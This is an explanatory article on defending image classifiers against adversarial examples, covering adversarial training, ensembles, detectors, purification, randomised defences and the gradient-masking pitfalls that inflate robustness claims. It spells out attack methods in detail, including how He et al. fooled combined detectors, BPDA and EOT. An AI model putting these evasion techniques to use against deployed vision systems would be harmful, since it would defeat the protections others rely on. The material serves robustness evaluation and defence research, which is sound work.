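# Combining adversarial training with other defences against adversarial examples

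## What is adversarial training, and why add other defences to it?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input to cause an error, and the model learns from the altered input paired with the correct answer. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and it is now the most widely studied defence against such attacks. But it stops only some attacks, requires extra computing time, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so researchers keep adding other defences, such as filters that clean pictures before they are classified or detectors that reject suspicious ones.

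### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran an automated attack on a picture of a horse from the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attack could raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their classifier, the most robust on record at the time, no longer labelled the altered picture a horse and, unusually, neither did people who looked at it. Changes too small for a person to notice are enough to fool an ordinary network, but an attack on a well-defended one sometimes has to change what the picture shows.

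The limit of 8 is the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon) and usually given as a fraction, 8/255. A norm measures the size of the change. The most common choice, the L-infinity norm, is the largest change to any single value, so with this budget a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 4/255. The L2 norm is the ordinary geometric length of the whole change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All of these norms only approximate whether two images look the same to a person, and the approximation fails for the horse.

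A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered pictures it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each picture within the budget. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack may lower it.

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows, which is part of what researchers call the threat model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which gave adversarial training its standard form, reports several attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all with a budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 86.0% against seven-step attacks computed on a normally trained copy, and 64.2% against attacks computed on a separate copy with the same adversarial training. When the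 attacker had access to the network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

The last of these settings is white-box, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as full access to the classifier and the defence, except for the outcome of any random choices made at test time. This access helps an attacker little unless they use it. A static attacker ignores the defence and runs standard methods, while an adaptive attacker studies the whole defence and designs the attack for it.

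AutoAttack, the most common test, lies between the two. It is a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the model's gradients, and it needs no tuning. Its creators, Croce and Hein, ran it on 49 published defences. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by AutoAttack. Its maintainers also invite adaptive attacks and treat the two as complementary, because an attack that must be designed separately for each defence can't be standardised.

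### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is on a picture x with correct label y. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is the defence, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss as small as possible. If the loss were small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice the defence depends on how well an algorithm approximates it.

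The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It begins at a random point within the budget around the picture and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. For example, the random start might move a colour value from 120 to 123. With a budget of 8, steps of 2 and a gradient that stays positive, the value then goes to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps per training picture on CIFAR-10.

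The training algorithm then treats the attacked picture as an ordinary one with its original label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It attacks the next batch of pictures using the new weights. The worst case shifts whenever the weights do, but Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that this procedure still reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found a true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment, and found that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

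They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse changes. For five pictures from each of two datasets, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points. The attack ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients.

Training against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack with a single large step, takes much less computation than training against a multi-step attack, but the network can learn to resist only FGSM. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with FGSM at a budget of 16/255 had an accuracy of 74.61% on clean inputs and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

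The multi-step version of adversarial training has held up against later attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking, meaning they gave the attack useless gradients while adversarial examples still existed near the original inputs. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two exceptions, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

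### What adversarial training leaves undone

Still, 47% means that the attacker succeeds more often than not. The figure has risen since, mostly through larger networks and huge amounts of synthetic training data, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. They also fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from model size, data and data quality. These predict a plateau near 90% however much computing power one uses. Part of the shortfall seems to come from the benchmark. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed what their labels said. The panel was small, but the resulting estimate of human accuracy, about 90%, matches the predicted plateau. The team estimates that closing the remaining gap of about 16 points between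 the best classifier and a person by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Mądry's network scored 95.2% on them after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 of 186 models from RobustBench with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. At the usual L-infinity budgets, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of the matches are approximate. Counting only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points and barely changes the other two. More data may not prevent the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*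 (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of network, that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. By Bartoldson's count, the ten-step attack commonly used on CIFAR-10 multiplies the computation for each training iteration by about nine, and according to *Generalist++* (2025), this still limits the method's use on large datasets. Faster variants have improved a good deal. The best fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gets a small network to 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack without the collapse described above. The only method that beats it in the comparison uses several attack steps and takes several times as much computation.

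Finally, the protection is specific to the attack the network trained on. Mądry's network for handwritten digits resisted perturbations up to the size it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that. Accuracy also drops when the attack uses a different norm. Scale has nearly closed this gap for L2 attacks, but the gap for L1 attacks is still wide. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a billion-parameter network on web-scale data, using only L-infinity attacks. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet was 71.0% against L-infinity attacks, 70.4% against L2 attacks and 46.7% against L1 attacks. An earlier and much smaller network in the same comparison scored 48.9%, 39.5% and 14.7%.

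### The figure to beat

The highest entries on RobustBench combine adversarial training with another defence. According to Bunzel's July 2026 survey, which found no entry newer than 2024, the top models on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet use MeanSparse. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues designed this addition in *MeanSparse* (2024) for networks that have already finished adversarial training. Inside the network, it replaces each signal close to its average value with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture and give the attacker something to exploit.

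| Benchmark and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training alone (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training alone (best base model on the leaderboard) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 78.86% | 62.12% |
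| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial training alone at large scale (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The baseline for adversarial training alone is 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 71.0% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is higher than any in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard. MeanSparse adds 1.57 points to the CIFAR-10 baseline and, on ImageNet, 2.56 points to a weaker network. Its designers concede that it masks gradients, which is a reason for caution about its AutoAttack scores. They also report that the gain appears under attacks that use no gradients, and that their own adaptive attack reduces it only slightly.

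The ImageNet rows also show why two comparisons are necessary. Comparing a network with and without an addition shows whether the addition works. Judging whether it was the best use of the effort also requires comparing its gain with that of the alternatives. Here, the larger training run gained over four times as much as the addition, though it used about fifteen times the computing power of the earlier record.

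### The other defences, and the hope behind combining them

Input transformations, such as compression or resizing, change the picture before it reaches the classifier to try to disrupt a finely tuned perturbation. Purification tries to reconstruct the picture as it was before the attack, usually with a generative model. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) purifies images with a tensor network, a compact factorised description of the image, and also tests this method in front of a robust classifier.

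Detectors flag inputs that look adversarial, without changing them, so the system can refuse to answer. Randomised defences apply a new random change to the input or the network on every use, so attackers cannot know exactly which version of the system they will face. Ensembles run several models on the same picture and combine their outputs. Other defences, such as MeanSparse, are modules that fit inside a network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a recent example.

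Certified methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes a network designed to allow such proofs by limiting how fast its output can change with its input. Randomized smoothing instead obtains a guarantee by classifying many noisy copies of the picture and taking a vote.

The case for combining defences rests on multiplying their failure rates. If three defences each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of attacks get through all three. That would beat the best CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, which gets about 25% of attacked pictures wrong. Adding a single defence could also help. Bartoldson's classifier loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, and a second defence that independently saved half of those pictures would lift robust accuracy to almost 84%, far more than any recent advance in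 adversarial training has gained on CIFAR-10.

This argument assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that beats the first layer is no more likely than any other to beat the second. The fact that each of the three layers lets through 50% of attacks doesn't guarantee this. If the same half of the attacks beats every layer, 50% still get through, just as they would with one layer. An adaptive attacker also searches within the budget for one change that gets past all the layers together, rather than picking attacks at random. In 2017, He and colleagues ran such searches against combinations of weak defences and found that the combinations were also weak.

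A fair test therefore compares the full system with its strongest component, under the same budget and against attackers who know their target completely and have designed the attack for it. Suppose an adversarially trained classifier has a robust accuracy of 55% by this measure, and the system scores 70% against a static attacker when two further layers are added in front of the classifier. The 70% doesn't show that the layers help, because the attack wasn't designed for the full system. If an adaptive attack on the full system lowers the score to 55%, the two layers have added no robustness, and if it lowers the score to 50%, they have made the classifier easier to fool.

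## What did He et al. find in 2017 when they combined weak defences?

By 2017, researchers had proposed many defences that stopped some attacks, but none that stopped most. That year, He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defences could be combined to make a strong one in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked two systems whose designers had chosen parts to complement each other, and a third that they assembled from unrelated detectors. An attacker who knew the design could get past all three with small changes to the picture.

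### Measuring a defence by the change needed to beat it

He et al. tested the defences against a white-box, adaptive attacker on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for an adversarial example near each of the others.

They set no perturbation budget. Instead of counting how many attacks succeed within a fixed limit, they looked for the smallest change that succeeds at all, using an attack by Carlini and Wagner that minimises

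$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot J(F(x'),\,y)$$

The first term is the squared L2 distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. The second is a penalty J, which falls as the classifier F gets closer to making the error the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between the two. The result for each defence is the average L2 distortion of the successful examples, which a good defence increases. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1.

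A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of 1.74. All the CIFAR-10 distortions below are much smaller than that, although an L2 attack may concentrate its change on a few values and exceed 8/255 there. Each average distortion is only an upper bound, as a measured robust accuracy is.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a detector based on how much a classifier's prediction changes when some fine detail is removed from a picture. The prediction barely changes for an ordinary picture but often changes a lot for an adversarial example. They removed detail mainly by colour reduction and median smoothing. Colour reduction rounds each value to one of a few levels, so at one bit every pixel becomes black or white. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Rounding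 erases small changes to many pixels and smoothing erases large changes to a few, so each should help detect attacks that the other misses.

The version that He and colleagues attacked runs the classifier on the original picture, the rounded one and the smoothed one, producing a list of class probabilities for each. It rejects the picture if the largest L1 distance between any two lists, which can range from 0 to 2, exceeds a threshold. Static attackers did badly against this kind of detector. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a follow-up note by the detector's designers, reported 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 at detecting Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

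He and colleagues first attacked each defence separately. Smoothing was easy to defeat because they could include the filter in the model and run the usual attack. Rounding blocks the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value. So they ran the attack on the classifier without rounding and checked after every step whether the rounded image also fooled it. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful example that changed the original image least.

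To attack the full detector, He et al. followed gradients from the original and smoothed branches together. The rounded branch supplied no gradient but still counted towards the final score. An attack succeeded only if the classifier got the example wrong and the example's score stayed below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for the detector's designers on MNIST. The attack succeeded on every picture in both datasets.

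| Defence | Average L2 distortion, MNIST | Average L2 distortion, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour reduction (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing (2×2) | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, combined in the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Smoothing alone did almost nothing, and a larger 5×5 filter made MNIST digits easier to attack (0.612). Colour reduction on MNIST helped mainly at one bit. At two bits the distortion was 1.69, and at three or more it was about the same as with no defence. Attacking the combination on MNIST took 23% more distortion than attacking colour reduction alone. MNIST images suit both methods unusually well because they are already nearly black and white, with large areas of one shade.

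On CIFAR-10 the combination appeared weaker than its best part, colour reduction, at 0.601 against 0.945. It can hardly be weaker in fact, because a picture must get nearly the same wrong answer from all three branches, including the colour-reduced one, to pass the detector. Almost any picture that beats the combination therefore also beats colour reduction by itself. The search against colour reduction probably missed some smaller changes, which would mean that 0.945 overstates its strength. Either way, there is no sign that combining the parts helped on CIFAR-10. The successful examples there had an average score of 0.168, while the unaltered pictures averaged 0.225, so on average the detector rated the attacks as less suspicious than the originals.

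Xu and colleagues replied in the 2018 conference version of their paper. They ran the same attack code against their own MNIST network and a newer detector with a much stricter threshold, 0.0029. The attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of all of them. They also objected that an attacker with no limit on how much they can change an image can redraw the digit. In the successful examples, the most altered pixel changed by 0.79 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1, and many of the images looked obviously wrong. When they capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1%.

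The objection to unlimited budgets is fair for MNIST, where a distortion of 4.76, spread evenly, changes every pixel by 0.17. The 1% figure is less convincing, because Xu and colleagues obtained it by clipping the perturbations from an attack that minimises L2 distortion. An attacker who knew about the cap would search within it from the start. They also tested only MNIST, although the distortions are smallest on CIFAR-10. Choosing the rounding cut-off at random reduced the success rate without the cap from 68% to 17%, but an attack on three cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%.

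Sharma and Chen (2018) showed in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that evading the detector didn't require a specially designed attack. They took the standard attacks that the detector had caught, ran them at stronger settings, and got past it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

### An ensemble of specialists

Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné designed the second system, specialists+1. It has one generalist network that recognises all ten digits and 20 specialists that each recognise only some of them. For each digit, one specialist covers the digits that attacks most often turn it into, and another covers the rest. They hoped that a change that makes the generalist misclassify a 4 as a 9 wouldn't also fool every specialist whose set includes 9.

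If the generalist and all the specialists trained on a certain digit classify the image as that digit, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks, which usually gives low confidence, and the user can reject the image. Abbasi and Gagné had found that static attacks produced low confidence.

For each image, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random and added up the penalty J over every network able to answer with that digit, so that one search worked on all of them together. They kept an example only if the ensemble's confidence in the wrong answer was above 0.999708, its average confidence on unaltered images. They succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for fooling a single ordinary classifier at its own usual level of confidence. The twenty extra networks therefore raised the distortion needed by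 about 6%.

In 33 cases, the random target was a digit that attacks commonly produce from the original. The specialists are designed to catch these confusions, yet the attacks needed less distortion than average (3.06) to cause them.

The measured gain depends heavily on whether the comparison is fair. In an earlier preprint, He and colleagues set no such confidence requirement and reported that the ensemble needed 81% more distortion than a single classifier. Most of that apparent gain disappeared once they required high confidence from both.

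### Three detectors that nobody designed to work together

For the third test, He and colleagues attached three published detectors to one CIFAR-10 classifier. Gong's detector is a separate network trained to tell ordinary pictures from adversarial ones. Metzen's does the same but takes its input from the classifier's inner layers. Feinman's estimates how closely the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer matches what ordinary pictures produce. The system rejects a picture if any of the three flags it.

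An attacker now has to fool the classifier and stay below three alarms. The trick is to turn this into the ordinary problem of fooling one classifier. Each detector j gives a score D_j(x), which is positive when the detector flags the picture. Since one alarm is enough for rejection, only the highest score matters:

$$D(x) = \max_j D_j(x)$$

Suppose the classifier F gives a score to each of N classes and answers with the highest. He and colleagues used a construction from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner to build a new classifier G with one more class, meaning "adversarial". G keeps F's score F_k(x) for each ordinary class k, and gives the extra class the score

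$$G_{\text{adv}}(x) = \big(1 + D(x)\big)\,\max_{k \le N} F_k(x)$$

If the highest ordinary class score is 10 and the highest detector score is 0.2, the extra class scores 1.2 × 10 = 12, so G answers "adversarial". If the highest detector score is −0.3 instead, the extra class scores 0.7 × 10 = 7, so G gives the same answer as F. This method works as long as the highest ordinary class score is positive. Any picture that G puts in a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled the classifier and passed all three detectors.

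The attacker can now run the original search with G in place of F. Because D is a maximum, the gradient at each step comes from the detector with the highest score. The search lowers that score until another detector's score is higher, then lowers that one. A fourth detector would add a term to the maximum, and the attacker could use the same method.

The average distortion rose by about 60%, from 0.11 for the classifier without detectors to 0.18 with all three. But spread evenly over the picture, 0.18 is less than 1/255 per colour value, which nobody would see. The 60% increase is also relative to no defence at all, while the comparison that matters is with the strongest detector alone. He et al. state that the three together need hardly more distortion than that detector, but they don't give separate figures for the three.

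They then made examples against one detector at a time and checked how often these also got past the other two.

| Examples made to fool | Also fool Gong's | Also fool Metzen's | Also fool Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector is the weakest of the three, catching only 4% of the examples made to fool Gong's detector alone. Gong's and Metzen's look like a better pair, because each catches roughly half of the examples made for the other. But an attacker can search for examples that fool every detector at once, and this joint search got past all three with a change too small to see. Using Gong's and Metzen's together therefore wouldn't necessarily halve the attacker's success. He et al. offer transferability, the tendency of an example made for one defence to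 fool another, as one possible reason why the combination added so little.

### How far the result reaches

None of the three combinations included a classifier trained with multi-step adversarial training. Gong's detector was trained on adversarial examples, but it only decides whether to reject an image, and the classifier behind it was ordinary. The experiments therefore tested only combinations of weak defences, and do not show what happens when one component is already fairly strong.

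Xu and colleagues tried one such combination on MNIST. They put the one-bit colour filter in front of a network with Mądry's adversarial training and attacked with changes of up to 0.4. Accuracy was 14.84% for the adversarially trained network alone, 87.60% for an ordinary network with the filter, and 94.21% for both defences together. The adversarially trained network did badly alone because it had trained only on changes of up to 0.3. The attacker was static and ignored the filter.

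Even so, some of this protection is probably real, because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. The filter rounds at 0.5, so a change of 0.4 can't flip them. Colour photographs have few such pixels, and reducing them to one-bit colour would remove detail the classifier needs.

The evidence is also limited to fewer than 200 small images. He and colleagues tested the specialists only on MNIST, because the networks were too inaccurate on CIFAR-10. They tested the detectors only on CIFAR-10. They expected larger models and datasets to be even easier to attack and cited earlier work in support, but did not test this.

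He et al. showed that three plausible combinations of defences failed, including two designed with complementary parts, and that an attacker can often handle several defences in one search. People often cite the paper, subtitled "Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong", as if it had shown that combining defences can't work. In the preprint, He et al. concluded that combining weak defences "does not significantly improve" robustness. In the final version, they changed this to "does not automatically improve" and added that "future work may find an effective combination of defenses".

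### Would many more weak defences help?

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) took the opposite view in *ATHENA*, and replied directly to He et al. by first titling their preprint "Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong". Their system trains a separate classifier for each of many image transformations, such as rotation, noise or compression, and combines the classifiers' predictions, for example by majority vote. It used up to 72 transformations on MNIST and 22 on CIFAR-100.

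Most of the evidence came from tests against weak attackers. In one test on CIFAR-100, the ensemble misclassified 34.64% of adversarial examples, compared with 50.4% for an adversarially trained network, but the attacker had made those examples against an undefended classifier and knew nothing about either defence. Meng and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge, using a simple method that added up single-step perturbations against one classifier after another. Only 7.4% of the examples fooled the majority vote under a tight limit on distortion, but 71.8% did under the loosest limit, where each example fooled 18 of the 22 classifiers on average. Meng and colleagues pointed out that the images made under the loosest limit were heavily distorted and took 34 seconds each to make.

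Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, designed better attacks on this system to find out whether its robustness came from the transformations or from the number of classifiers. They split the 72 transformations into 14 that are exactly reversible (shifts, flips and rotations) and 58 that lose information, such as blurring, compression and added noise.

Reversible transformations are easy to attack. If a network sees every digit turned by 90 degrees, the attacker can turn the image, attack it, and turn it back. On MNIST, multi-step examples made against one of these networks fooled the others about 60% of the time on average. The examples that transferred best came from the network trained on digits shifted to the top left. Attacking that network alone reduced the accuracy of the 14-network majority vote from 99.70% to 16.74%.

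Liao and colleagues also attacked all the networks together. At each step they computed a perturbation for every network not yet fooled, undid the transformations, and combined the results into one change, stopping when the change reached a size limit. This reduced the vote's accuracy to 16.65%, with about half the distortion of the single-network attack. Multi-step attacks fooled each network individually on at least 4,958 of 5,000 test images, so the ensemble has some robustness, but not much for 14 networks.

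Liao and colleagues could not map a perturbation back to the original image for the transformations that lose information. They used examples made against a plain network outside the ensemble and varied how many networks voted.

| Networks in the majority vote | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 14 reversible | 33.24% | 9.20% |
| 14 irreversible | 50.81% | 11.94% |
| 28 irreversible | 51.22% | 11.51% |
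| 42 irreversible | 47.54% | 12.63% |
| 56 irreversible | 48.92% | 10.77% |

On MNIST, the irreversible transformations helped, but using four times as many networks gave no further gain. On FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, hardly anything helped. The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker made no use of the ensemble. An attack that approximated the gradients of the irreversible transformations would probably lower these accuracies. The study supports He and colleagues' result and extends it to much larger ensembles, again without including an adversarially trained classifier.

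### Choosing at random among different kinds of defence

The best case against a pessimistic reading comes from Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues' *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022). Their system draws on defences with very different designs. On CIFAR-10 it had seven members: two versions of a defence that applies random transformations, two networks trained with a variant of adversarial training, two spiking networks (a design loosely based on biological neurons) with no special defence, and a two-network defence that deliberately perturbs each picture before classifying it.

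They first measured transfer, as He and colleagues had, but got a very different result. On average, examples made to beat one defence fooled another only 21.62% of the time. Examples made against one of the random-transformation defences fooled the adversarially trained vision transformer, which has a different architecture, just 0.8% of the time. Most of the exceptions involved defences that shared an architecture. Examples made against the transformer fooled the two-network defence, which also contains a transformer, 78.3% of the time. Shared architecture may explain much of the difference from 2017, when all three detectors were built on the same classifier.

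If few examples fool two defences, a defender can gain by choosing one at random for each picture. Rathbun and colleagues treated the choice as a game. They made a table of the robust accuracy r of every defence d under every attack a, and looked for the probabilities λ that give the best result against the worst attack:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{a}\;\sum_d \lambda_d\, r_{d,a}$$

If each of two defences has 0% accuracy against its own attack and 90% against the other's, choosing between them with a coin toss gives 45% against either attack. But if a third attack reduces both to 10%, the coin toss also gives 10%. Choosing at random therefore helps only if no attack works on both defences, or if the attacker doesn't find one.

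Linear programming solves this game quickly. In the solution for CIFAR-10, the system uses an adversarially trained network 36.5% of the time and one of the undefended spiking networks 27% of the time. That spiking network has 0% accuracy against an attack aimed at it, but attacks aimed at the other defences often fail to fool it.

At a budget of about 8/255, the best single defence, an adversarially trained network, had a robust accuracy of 45%. Choosing randomly among single defences raised this to 56%, and allowing the system to choose groups of defences that vote raised it to 63%. When the system could also reject pictures on which the vote had no clear winner, it correctly classified or rejected 82.31% of attacks, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell to 82.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the best single defence reached 11%, the combination 24.5%, and the version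 with rejection 57.4%.

These results beat the strongest component by a wide margin. One weakness is that Rathbun and colleagues attacked every defence individually and in pairs, but never all seven together. Another is that the defender knew the full list of attacks in advance. The researchers set the probabilities using 800 examples from each attack and tested the system on 200 others from the same attacks, so the test included no new kind of attack.

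Their own experiments suggest that stronger attacks would matter a great deal. Two undefended networks that vote and can reject inputs had a robust accuracy of 60.4% on CIFAR-10 under one attack, but only 10.4% under a modified version that accounted for the voting rule. On Tiny ImageNet, the same change reduced a similar pair's robust accuracy from 85.3% to 0%. An ensemble of three undefended networks kept 54.6% against their multi-model attack, more than their best adversarially trained network achieved alone. Because undefended networks have almost no robustness of their own, that figure mostly reflects a failed attack.

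The 63% and 82.31% are therefore upper bounds, possibly loose. Adversarial training alone has since reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, though with far more training data and computation. Rathbun and colleagues wrote down an objective for attacking every member of the system at once. In the main experiments they ran this attack only on pairs, because larger groups needed too much computation and the attack worked poorly on them.

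## How can one tell whether an added layer contributes anything?

When an attack fails on a combined system, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Let A be a system's true robust accuracy and s the share of pictures that have an adversarial example the attack failed to find. The measured accuracy is then A + s, and the measured gain from adding a layer is

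$$\underbrace{(A_{\text{system}}-A_{\text{base}})}_{\text{real gain}}+\underbrace{(s_{\text{system}}-s_{\text{base}})}_{\text{false gain}}$$

Researchers have refined their attacks on plain adversarially trained networks for years, so s is probably small for the base. A new layer often weakens those attacks without removing any adversarial examples, usually by masking gradients. The second term then grows, and the layer seems to help even if the real gain is zero or negative.

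### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gradient masking that a defence's design can cause, including shattered and stochastic gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a step such as rounding or numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from defences that use fresh randomness on every run, so a gradient from one run describes a version of the system that the attacker will probably never meet again.

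Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence chains many computations, as a purifier does when it cleans a picture in repeated steps. Computing the gradient means multiplying the effects of all the steps. Over 100 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by a tenth at each step becomes nearly 14,000 times as large.

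Athalye et al. also gave attackers a remedy for each. For shattered gradients they introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a filter g cleans the picture before the classifier f sees it. Most filters change a picture only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the filter's derivative as that of a function that changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

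The attacker runs the picture x̂ through the real filter, computes the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture, and uses that gradient to change the unfiltered picture.

For example, take a filter that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. It turns 117 into 112, and a tiny change to 117 doesn't change the result, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at 112 instead. If that gradient is positive, the attack raises the value in steps of 2, first to 119, which the filter still turns into 112, and then to 121, which it turns into 128. The attacker's change of 4 has become a change of 16 in the classifier's input.

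BPDA also works for layers that change their input a lot, as long as the attacker can find a differentiable function that behaves similarly. The attacker should use this substitute only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in place of the real layer in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. Because the gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

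For stochastic gradients, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If the defence applies a random change t, drawn from a distribution T, the attacker targets the average output. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from K random draws:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x f(t_k(x))$$

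With 20 draws, each step costs 20 times as much, and the random error in the gradient falls by a factor of about 4.5.

When the purifier g is a long computation that makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating it. They look for a function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). They then search over z and attack f(h(z)), which contains the classifier f but not the purifier.

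### Warning signs

Masking can also happen by accident, so Athalye et al. listed five results that should make a researcher suspect it.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack | More steps should only help, so the longer search is probably getting stuck |
| An attack without gradients beats one with full access | The second attacker has all the first one's information and more |
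| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some pictures | With no limit, the attacker can turn any picture into one of another class |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none | The gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one |

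A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask gradients. The adversarially trained baseline needs the same checks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Li and colleagues found that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and one other parameter. A baseline that masks gradients has a large s of its own, which could hide a real gain from the added layer.

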